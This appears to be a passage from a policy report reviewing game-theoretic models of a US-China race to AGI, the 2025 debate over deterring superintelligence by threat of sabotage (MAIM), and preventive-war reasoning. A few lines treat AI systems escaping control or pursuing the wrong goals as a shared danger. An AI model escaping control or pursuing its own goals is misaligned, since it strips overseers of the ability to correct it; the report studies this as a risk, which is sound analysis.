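Tan, whose paper first circulated in December 2025, models a state's decision whether to deploy AGI. The size of a shared disaster does not affect that decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases in which a state expects a net loss from deploying but still prefers that to losing the race. Suppose deployment costs 4 and is 80 percent likely to be safe. If each side would lose 100 in a disaster, the region covers prizes between 5 and 30. If each side would lose 1,000, it covers prizes between 5 and 255.

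The prospect of a larger disaster can even speed deployment. If a state thinks its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only 70 percent, then deploying first seems to make a disaster 20 percentage points less likely. That adds 20 to the value of going first if the loss from a disaster is 100, and 200 if the loss is 1,000. Both states can reason this way at once, although they can't both be right about whose system is safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out this uncertainty, since their states know how a rival with a given capability will behave. In this case, being able to inspect a rival's safety work as well as its progress would help.

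Tan expects reliable monitoring of a rival's progress to have two effects. If it shows that the rival can't deploy for a long time, a state can stop hurrying and judge its own system on its merits. If it shows that the rival is almost ready, a state that is behind may rush to deploy an unsafe system rather than lose everything. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with an agreement to share the gains. In the model, an equal split removes the reason to deploy first.

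This argument is plausible and resembles the bomb project's shift from open publication to secrecy, but the mathematics doesn't prove it, because none of Tan's equations includes a belief about how far the rival has come. The two predictions about monitoring come from reasoning about the model and are not derived from it.

### When both sides agree on the facts

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, assume that two states have the same information and agree on the benefits and risks. Each chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects risks. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either state accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A state that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance y of being first, which is less than half. The race is a prisoner's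 dilemma, in which each state does better by accelerating whatever the other does, if

(0.5 - y) × (A - B) > c

If c is larger, the game becomes a coordination game. Each state prefers the normal pace if the other keeps to it, and accelerates if the other does.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and y is 0.3, so the left-hand side is 16. If c is 10, two cautious states get 60 each, but either could get 66 by accelerating alone, so both accelerate and get 50 each. If c is 30, a state that accelerated alone would get 46 instead of 60, so mutual caution is stable.

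The report's condition covers stakes and odds but leaves out uncertainty about the rival, which is easy to add. Suppose a state is unsure which pace its rival has secretly chosen. With c at 30, it should stay cautious as long as it thinks the chance that the rival is accelerating is below 47 percent. With c at 17, just past the point where the dilemma turns into a coordination game, the limit is 6 percent. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, with acceleration in place of the first shot. When the danger is only slightly greater than the advantage of speed, a little suspicion is enough to restart the race, so verification is very useful. When c is 10, verification does not help by itself, because a state would accelerate even if it were certain that its rival was not.

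Abraham and colleagues then let the game run for many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Until it arrives, caution may bring benefits such as useful products and fewer accidents. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the one-time gain from accelerating is 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in a given round, caution holds as long as its payoff per round is about 0.7 higher than that of acceleration. If the chance is 50 percent, the payoff has to be 6 higher. A state that thinks AGI is close therefore has less reason to be cautious, even if nothing else about its rival has changed. The threat of accelerating in response to cheating can also support caution, but only if cheating can be detected.

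Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play in a second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The analysis begins with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, and finds that each does best to sabotage the other. Adding AI-built "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes makes the outcome worse each time. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds dangers that build up over time and affect both states, such as misuse, proliferation or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

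The two papers disagree about the effect of repetition because it can either reward patience or create more occasions for harm, and a modeller has to decide which. Root's is also the only one of these models that is not about accidents. But its instability comes from the available moves and their payoffs, and ignorance of the rival's position is not among the stated sources.

### The case for a pause

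The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each state's own interest. In its model, a state either pauses completely or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The model calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be, relative to the value of a safe win, for a state to pause.

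In a winner-takes-all race between two equal states with a decisiveness of 10, both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the harm is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, each will pause if it trusts the other to, which is the coordination game from the RAND report. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. At a decisiveness of 5, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so pausing makes sense at much lower levels of harm.

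Roussel and colleagues describe lower decisiveness as greater technological uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether superintelligence can be built at all, and conclude that such doubt favours a pause. But in their equations one of the two states always wins, and they measure uncertainty as 1/m. Their model therefore shows that luck in the race favours a pause, which agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues. To represent doubt about whether superintelligence can be built, the model would need to include a chance that neither state wins.

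The states can also be unequal. With a capability gap of 0.3 and a decisiveness of 10, the leader pauses even if it gives no weight to avoiding a catastrophe, because it can usually win with full safety. The laggard races unless it considers a catastrophe at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. When it races, it wins about 18 percent of the time, so the overall risk of catastrophe is under 3 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race. A responsible leader might accept that risk, or it might find an 18 percent chance of losing unacceptable and look for another way to stop the laggard, which the model doesn't include.

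Both states in this model know the gap between them. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that a pause would be easier to sustain if they did not, citing Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The cited result comes from a model in which the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the opposite for less decisive races, where Roussel and colleagues think a pause is most promising.

They also argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more harmful, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. This is evidence of growing alarm, but it doesn't show that any government puts the harm at 1.6 or 8.9 times the value of winning. Two of the seven contributors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it can be made safely.

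In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, November 2026), Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. The RAND model supports this conclusion only if the danger outweighs the advantage of speed and each government is confident enough that the other is holding back. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, restraint is rational without that confidence only if a catastrophe would be many times worse than losing, or if the race is far from decisive.

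### Which results survive

In every model that includes these factors, races become safer when coming second is less bad and when a small lead matters less. Modellers describe the first factor as lower enmity, a smaller winner's advantage or a larger share for the loser. Both factors depend on what the technology would do for its owner, and uncertainty about that is what this report earlier called payoff uncertainty. A government that doesn't know how much it would lose by coming second, and plans for the worst, will behave as if enmity were high.

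The prospect of a large enough shared disaster restrains the racers in the models of Roussel and of Abraham, where a state's own caution can make a catastrophe less likely, but not in Tan's model, where the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system.

Openness has no consistent effect in these models. Only two of them vary what the states know about each other's capability, and in the one that allows for luck, the effect changes sign. The effect also changes with the spread of capabilities, and Stafford and colleagues' results suggest that it changes with enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify, so a government deciding whether to reveal its progress would have to guess at the most important factor.

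None of these models combines a hidden AI programme, the chance of an accident and the option of attack. Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programmes has a hidden programme and an attacker, but the attacker isn't racing. In Emery-Xu's model, states race without knowing each other's progress but can't attack each other. This omission matters because a leader that proves how far ahead it is could make an accident less likely and an attack more likely. If two states learn that one of them is far ahead, the race models mostly predict less corner-cutting, since the leader has room to be careful and the laggard has little hope of winning. But by Fearon's logic of preventive war, a laggard that can no longer win the race might attack the leader's data centres while it still can. If the two learn that they are level, neither has to fear being left far behind soon, but both have the strongest reason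 to neglect safety.

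## The 2025 dispute over deterring superintelligence by threat of sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on an option that most of the race models leave out, attacking a rival's AI programme. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, at the time. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the United States and China from trying to dominate each other through AI. It calls this mutual deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. Critics at several research institutes soon objected that neither country could see enough of the other's progress for the threat to work safely.

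### The proposal

If only one state had superintelligence, it could design new weapons far faster than anyone else and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the critics, that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. The rivals would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. Both dangers give them a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

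Hendrycks and Khoja think that rivals also have the means to carry out sabotage. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state that bids for dominance should therefore expect sabotage, which gives it less reason to bid. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that this form of deterrence would become normal as governments recognised the possibility.

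The sabotage would begin with small, covert steps, such as spoiling a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Open cyberattacks would come next, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities beyond AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side a chance to back down.

Hendrycks's main example of a development that would justify sabotage is an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. He expects a recursion to take months, and thinks that outsiders could notice and disrupt it. MAIM relies on outsiders noticing, because a rival that cannot tell a recursion from the work behind an ordinary commercial chatbot does not know when to act. The proposal therefore includes espionage, inspections and talks about red lines. It also advises states to build data centres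 far from cities, and not to fortify them so heavily that others become alarmed.

### Retaliation after an attack, sabotage before one

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a government leaves its rival's missiles alone and fires only after the rival has fired, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) it acts against a rival that has attacked nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja call such action preemption, though it is a preventive attack.

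MAIM also relies on a different kind of threat from MAD. MAD is deterrence by punishment, in which an attacker may succeed but will suffer too much for it to be worthwhile. The lower steps of MAIM are deterrence by denial, in which the state expects its project to fail. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it requires both sides to keep a first strike ready, whereas peace held during the Cold War because neither superpower could gain from one.

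In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and check whether each applies to AI. They wrote the article while working at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and credit some of its points to RAND.

| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable line | AI improves gradually, with no clear line to cross |
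| The defender can see missiles coming | Development may be hidden, or visible but hard to interpret |
| The defender knows who fired | AI could imitate another country's methods of attack |
| Forces survive to strike back | Unknown |
| Retaliation is almost certain to do its damage | Developers can rebuild data centres or move the work |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | An advanced AI system might escape control |
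| Both sides understand the arrangement | Governments have not adopted the idea |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so it needs neither forces that survive a first strike nor certainty about who attacked. They argue that a government has a reason to hold back if it expects its project to be sabotaged, whoever the saboteur may be.

The point about surviving forces is right, but attribution still matters. The early steps of the escalation ladder are supposed to communicate a particular government's growing alarm and its willingness to go further. If a training run fails for no visible reason, the laboratory may not realise it has been warned, or it may mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage.

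Their answer also makes the visibility problem harder, because a government that plans sabotage must act on a forecast, like any preventive attacker, whereas one that plans to retaliate can wait for the attack.

### False alarms and missed warnings

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold takes up this weakness in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He accepts much of MAIM's reasoning and calls it a necessary starting point, but he thinks the United States and China will often misread each other. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and provoke retaliation by sabotaging a harmless programme. Or American spies might miss a powerful new design for AI models, and China would win the race unopposed.

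Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. The first is that governments watch chips, computing power and data centres, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors and surprised senior American officials. His second reason is that a breakthrough might come and go before intelligence agencies understood it. The third is that at least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced AI, many of them at several sites, so there is a lot to monitor.

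A spy who learns how far a rival has come may also learn how to catch up, so the target can't tell monitoring from theft. Each government also has an incentive to hide its progress and spread false reports that it is behind, because rivals are less likely to sabotage a state that looks harmless.

A government with alarming but incomplete information about a rival's AI progress can wait or attack. If the rival is close to superintelligence, waiting is disastrous and attacking may save the government. If the rival is far from it, attacking starts a needless conflict. Arnold argues that a fearful government may choose to attack because retaliation might harm it less than permanent domination.

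He also describes a spiral in which each side reasons that the other will attack if it believes superintelligence is near, that such an attack would mean defeat, and that it must therefore attack first. This resembles Schelling's householder and burglar, except that shooting the burglar stops him from shooting back. Destroying a rival's data centres does not stop its hackers or its missiles, so the attacker's own data centres are as exposed as before, and the rival now has a grievance. The fear of sabotage therefore gives a government better reasons to hurry, hide and disperse its work than to strike first. A government does have a reason to strike early if it believes that the rival's AI will soon be able to block any attack. Mazarr points out that a state could block attacks in this way if it reached superintelligence before anyone hit it.

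### Red lines that outsiders cannot watch

Arnold assumes there is something definite to observe. David Abecassis doubts this in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could escape human control. He says a red line can deter only if nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing it, the other side can detect a crossing, and both sides know where the line is.

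In his view, a ban on fully automated AI research fails the first two requirements. AI already helps researchers, and its share of the work grows smoothly, so a state can approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. A model built to write commercial software will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended it. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do. A finished model may also gain abilities later, with more training or better tools.

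A line drawn at the start of a recursion also comes very late. If the recursion produced superintelligence within days or weeks, a rival might see it and still have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years. Nobody has observed a recursion, so a cautious government can't rely on either figure. If it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a recursion would last only a week, it may decide to act before one begins, when all it can see is ordinary research.

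Abecassis argues that the plan to improve visibility is circular. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections instead of relying on spies. But the threat is to sabotage dangerous projects, and without inspections the state can't tell which projects are dangerous. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets it can see, such as harmless data centres or sites that have nothing to do with AI. Abecassis calls this unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that deterrence by sabotage requires red lines that can be monitored, and it lists how states could monitor each other's AI work as an open research question.

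Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can watch factories and buildings far more easily than research. This would prevent or delay many benefits of AI, including ones that threaten nobody.

Within weeks of the proposal, a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), warned that governments might attack prematurely if they misjudged a rival's progress. Mazarr later restated the argument. He finds it hard to imagine information about a rival's AI good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious moment to start one. He argues that each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

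Arnold and the RAND critics both call the problem one of intelligence, but they worry about different governments. Arnold's government is tempted to attack because it expects to lose everything by waiting. The RAND critics' government has announced that it will attack at a certain point but does not know whether that point has been reached. It could face pressure to act even if it were calm about AI, because failing to respond would show that its threat was empty.

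### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Even a well-informed government might not be able to stop its rival. Abecassis argues that interfering with a training run only delays the developer, which can go back to the last good copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage but never stopped them. He admits that the sample is small, and the designers of an exercise decide how well sabotage works in it.

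Delay can be worth a lot, though. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM only has to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more reliable. Mazarr objects that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That would matter to a government trying to end a rival's AI industry, but delaying a single leading project might require hitting only a few sites, if the project still depended on a few very large data centers.

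Rehman and colleagues raised a more awkward problem. A state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers sabotage, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat need not cover the whole programme. If rivals promise to sabotage only a recursion, a state can keep its other AI work by avoiding one. A state that wanted to resist would have to spend heavily on fortifying its data centres, which would reveal its intentions. This is a good answer if the rivals can tell a recursion from other research. If they can't, avoiding a recursion doesn't protect a state's other work, and the RAND objection still applies.

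Wildeford and Delaney question whether a state would dare to carry out the threat. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders would have to weigh that risk before attacking an American AI project, and they might prefer American dominance to a nuclear war. They might also be unsure whether AI would bring dominance. This uncertainty about the payoff makes an attack less likely, but it also means a real bid for dominance could go unanswered.

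After Hendrycks and Khoja had replied, Delaney returned to the question alone in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Delaney imagines that the United States is in the lead and breaks the argument into three claims: China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, this expectation must lead China to take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and the United States must then back down rather than risk a world war.

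He gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent. China has strong reasons and good means to follow American research, much of which is poorly protected. But many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, and even if China had an accurate picture of American laboratories, it might not be able to tell what their work would lead to. China also might not notice in time if superintelligence arrived too fast, and if it arrived too slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive lead.

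He gives the second claim about 60 percent. He has doubts because missile strikes on another country's civilian companies are far outside normal behaviour, and China would fear retaliation and might expect to catch up by copying American models. He also gives the third claim about 60 percent, because most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, though hawks might prevail or Washington might think China was bluffing. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months.

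These are one analyst's guesses, and multiplying them magnifies small changes. If each claim were 80 percent likely, the total would be about 51 percent, and at 50 percent each it would be 12.5 percent. The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows that poor information about a rival can lead to inaction as well as panic. If China does not understand American progress, the first claim fails and China does not act. Delaney's 25 percent also includes cases in which sabotage takes place, so it isn't the chance of a peaceful balance.

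### Ambiguity about the line

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs exact red lines and write that "ambiguity can be an asset". American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody has specified how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no one has brought down the American power grid. Laws also work with vague terms such as "reasonable". But Hendrycks and Khoja consider a threat to act against "AGI" too vague to guide anyone, and they want governments to keep discussing which developments they would find intolerable. If talks fail, a small first act of sabotage can show that a state has crossed the line.

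Delaney is sceptical about MAIM but adds an example in its favour. Nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down. Russia would probably be bolder if it knew it could always fly in without consequences.

In all these examples the other side can see what happened. A blackout is obvious to the government that suffers it, a court hears evidence about what a driver did before deciding whether it was reasonable, and radar tracks the jet. Only the response is in doubt, which is threshold uncertainty. The American policy on Taiwan that Abecassis uses to explain deterrence fits the same pattern. Everyone would notice an invasion, but Washington doesn't say whether it would fight.

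Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recursion would be worth 20 more to a state than ordinary AI development, and that the state would lose 100 if sabotaged. A rival with a clear view of the state's AI work sabotages 60 percent of recursions and, by mistake, 5 percent of ordinary programmes. Starting a recursion then raises the state's expected loss from 5 to 60. That increase of 55 exceeds the gain of 20, so the state holds back.

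Now suppose the rival often mistakes one kind of programme for the other, and sabotages 35 percent of recursions and 25 percent of ordinary programmes. A recursion then adds only 10 to the expected loss, which is too little to deter the state. A state that holds back is also five times as likely to be sabotaged as before.

If the rival can see the state's progress clearly but keeps secret the point at which it would sabotage, the threat still works. Suppose sabotage would mean a loss of 100, and the state guesses that the risk is 5 percent if AI does a third of its research, 25 percent if AI does two thirds, and 60 percent if AI does all of it. Moving from a third to two thirds adds 20 to the expected loss, and moving from two thirds to all adds 35. Since going all the way is worth only 20, the state should stay at a third, even though it doesn't know exactly what would trigger sabotage.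 Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance works in the same way, because the danger grows with each step and the state can stop. Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right that a vague threat can deter, but only if the chance of sabotage depends on what the threatened state does.

Another difficulty with their cyber example is that the nuclear threat that protects the American power grid may also protect American AI projects. A Chinese planner can't be sure that Washington would treat a cyberattack on a huge data centre as less serious than an attack on critical infrastructure. This ambiguity would then restrain the saboteur at least as much as the state that is racing ahead. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy that uses it, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation, fortify its AI projects, and deliberately make it hard for China to judge how advanced they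 were or where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreement on red lines. If China couldn't see American progress and feared the worst, it might not be restrained at all.

### Whether the race or the threat causes the danger

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would plausibly push states towards "early or miscalculated escalation". A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. But they say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Their proposal would reduce it by adding inspections, agreed signals and small first steps.

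Their argument about the cause is persuasive. Arnold's fearful government could start thinking about bombing data centres without any doctrine, simply because it believed that its rival was about to gain permanent power over it. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same link in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They find preventive war especially plausible if a rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination, which is Fearon's commitment problem. They nevertheless think that carefully designed deterrence might be part of an alternative to racing.

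MAIM does not necessarily make the danger smaller. A government that announces it will sabotage certain projects has to prepare the means, and its rivals have to hide or protect their projects. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attacks on AI projects to become more acceptable as governments grasp the stakes. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also make an attack prompted by a false alarm easier to order and justify.

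Whether MAIM would help depends partly on how frightened governments already are. Mazarr writes that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect a sudden, decisive defeat. American officials think they are ahead and will stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which the use of AI matters as much as its capability. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one side could seize control. Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that either country would gain a decisive lead, because they were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one.

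If Mazarr is right about what leaders believe, a doctrine of sabotage would give them a new reason for fear and little protection. But if they already believe a decisive lead is possible, many would consider sabotage anyway, and agreed signals and inspections would be an improvement. Mazarr admits that beliefs matter at least as much as reality, and that a visible breakthrough could change them. Some of the RAND critics have since worked on other answers, including Frelinger and Mueller, whose *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) proposes making the AI industry better able to survive an attack.

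The defenders also argue persuasively that rivals who distrust each other are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and respond to it, so any serious agreement needs both monitoring and a threat. Delaney likewise thinks that a lasting balance would depend on verification. But Abecassis's circle still applies at the start of an agreement, when the threats are in place but inspections have not begun.

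Spying might supply the missing information, though not equally to both sides. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories are poorly protected and China's closed political system makes foreign spying there harder, even though many Chinese companies publish their models. If so, the United States would be less well informed and more likely to act on a false alarm. Delaney writes that a preference for MAIM would imply, among other measures, keeping American laboratories below the highest level of security so that rivals can see what is going on. Rivals with that much access may also be able to steal the models.

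## How leaders might act on uncertain estimates of AI progress

Whether threats of sabotage would calm or alarm the United States and China depends on what their leaders would do with doubtful reports about each other's AI. There is little evidence on this, and no government is publicly known to have attacked another's AI programme to stop it from pulling ahead. Researchers have instead applied the theory of preventive war to AGI and run exercises in which people play officials in a crisis. A few real surprises, such as the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, also provide some evidence.

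### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, set out the variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and applied them to AGI in three scenarios. They examined what would follow politically if rapid progress towards AGI continued, without forecasting whether it will arrive. They judged the probability of war low, but thought a state more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. They reached the same conclusions in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

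Models of preventive war suggest some reasons why the leader might be more dangerous than the laggard, although most of the debate pictures the laggard as the attacker. The laggard seems to have more to lose, since it faces domination, while a leader whose monopoly ends only returns to something like parity. But a laggard has to guess from outside how close its rival is to AGI and what AGI would do for it, and it can hope to copy or steal the technology instead of bombing it. A state that already has AGI knows from experience what it is worth, and may also have used it to improve its weapons and its defences against retaliation.

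Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laggard would lose 100 under its rival's monopoly but sees only a 30 percent chance of one, so its expected loss from waiting is 30. The leader would lose only 40 if its monopoly ended, but it is 90 percent sure that this is about to happen, so its expected loss from waiting is 36. If the laggard would lose 55 by attacking and the leader would lose 20, only the leader attacks. On this explanation, the better-informed state is more likely to attack. But the explanation also requires AGI to greatly reduce the losses from attacking a nuclear power. If the leader would also lose 55 by attacking, neither state would attack.

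The United States did not go to war to keep its atomic monopoly in the late 1940s, which fits the low absolute probability of preventive war. However, it had expected the monopoly to last longer.

Burdette and Demelash think the odds of attack are highest when leaders believe that AGI will be extremely powerful. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thought this created a dilemma for people who advise governments. In his newsletter, Import AI, he asked whether it is better to teach policymakers how much powerful AI could change the world, or to mostly avoid the subject and hope that AI brings stability when it arrives. He noted that most people would immediately choose to inform them, but he didn't think the case for that was conclusive. Avoiding the subject would work only if everyone did it, and the heads of AI companies already discuss it publicly.

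Uncertainty about AGI could also make an attack less likely. According to *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language notice of another RAND paper on preventive action, this uncertainty may either strengthen the pressure to act or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

### What a rival's AGI could take away

The more a rival's AGI could harm a country, the more that country's leaders stand to lose by waiting. James Fearon, whose account of commitment problems helps explain why states attack early, argues that AGI could do less between nuclear powers than many people assume. His chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

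Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 2 percent of China's population and 7 percent of America's. Before 1945 a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade, however rich the invader is. Economic growth from AGI would therefore not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

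To escape nuclear deterrence, a state with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. For a first strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at the same time, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 37 percent. Backup systems would improve the odds, but Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate them reliably, because there would be no real data to learn from. A leader considering such a strike would not know the chance of losing several cities.

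Hacking the rival's command system would disable it only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The rival could disconnect its systems from outside networks more thoroughly and verify orders with printed random codes. A perfect missile defence would have to cope with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. If it worked anyway, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the defended country, and Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. A colleague of his suggests that if AGI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

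If Fearon is right, a government loses less by waiting. In the earlier example, a government would lose 55 by attacking and 100 if its rival won the race, so it attacks only when it is more than 55 percent sure that the rival is about to win. If its nuclear weapons limit the loss from a rival victory to 40, it will wait even if it is certain that the rival is about to win, and better intelligence about the rival's progress will not change its decision.

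The argument is weaker for a government that is not sure Fearon is right. Suppose it gives his view an 80 percent chance and thinks it would lose 100 if he is wrong. Its expected loss is 52, so it still waits. If it thinks it would lose 1,000 instead, its expected loss is 232, mostly from the 20 percent chance that he is wrong, and it attacks once it is about 24 percent sure of its rival's progress.

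In his chapter, Fearon compares this kind of reasoning to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if people may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would also make little sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own leaders with such powers. He admits that he has no answer if AGI could brainwash the people who control nuclear weapons, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in that case. His argument is a good reason to distrust fears without any limit, but it doesn't show how large a loss a government should plan for.

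Nuclear weapons also protect a state's vital interests better than its lesser ones. Fearon thinks the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might take or hold territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If a state could find every intrusion in its own networks and disable its rival's command systems, its conventional forces would have a great advantage, at least for a time. Defenders can respond to most of these threats if they have time to build and adjust, so a state that greatly underestimates its rival's progress might start too late. Fearon also finds it plausible that AGI would be more destabilising if it arrived faster, because panicked responses and harmful uses would be more likely.

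If both sides can break into each other's military networks, commanders can't be sure that their own systems will work, and can't tell whether a failure is an ordinary fault or an enemy's doing. Fearon suggests that this doubt could be a mild force for peace, because it makes any complex operation riskier to start.

Leaders will act on what they believe AGI can do, and they may be wrong. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that even if a disarming strike is not technically feasible, fear that a rival will soon be able to carry one out could motivate a preventive attack. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes its deterrent is about to fail. The American government acted on a mistaken belief about weapons in Iraq in 2003. Fearon guesses that leaders who thought a first strike had become more promising would still be unlikely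 to plan one in cold blood. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike, which is Schelling's problem of the burglar and the householder.

Leaders can also underestimate the threat from a rival's AI progress. If the Chinese sceptics of language models whom Delaney mentions are wrong, China may go on working on other designs while the United States pulls ahead. This mistake would make China less likely to attack preventively, at least until it discovered the error.

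### Exercises in which people play leaders

RAND runs a series of exercises, called Infinite Potential, on how the US government might respond to crises caused by AI. In each exercise, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the president's senior security advisers, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). They hear about a crisis, discuss it and recommend a response, then do the same after the crisis has developed. Players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with different groups. Girven, writing for RAND, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise, and more than 1,400 player hours. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

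*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the results of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the question of uncertain progress, which RAND ran six times. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that it considered AGI and asked the government for support.

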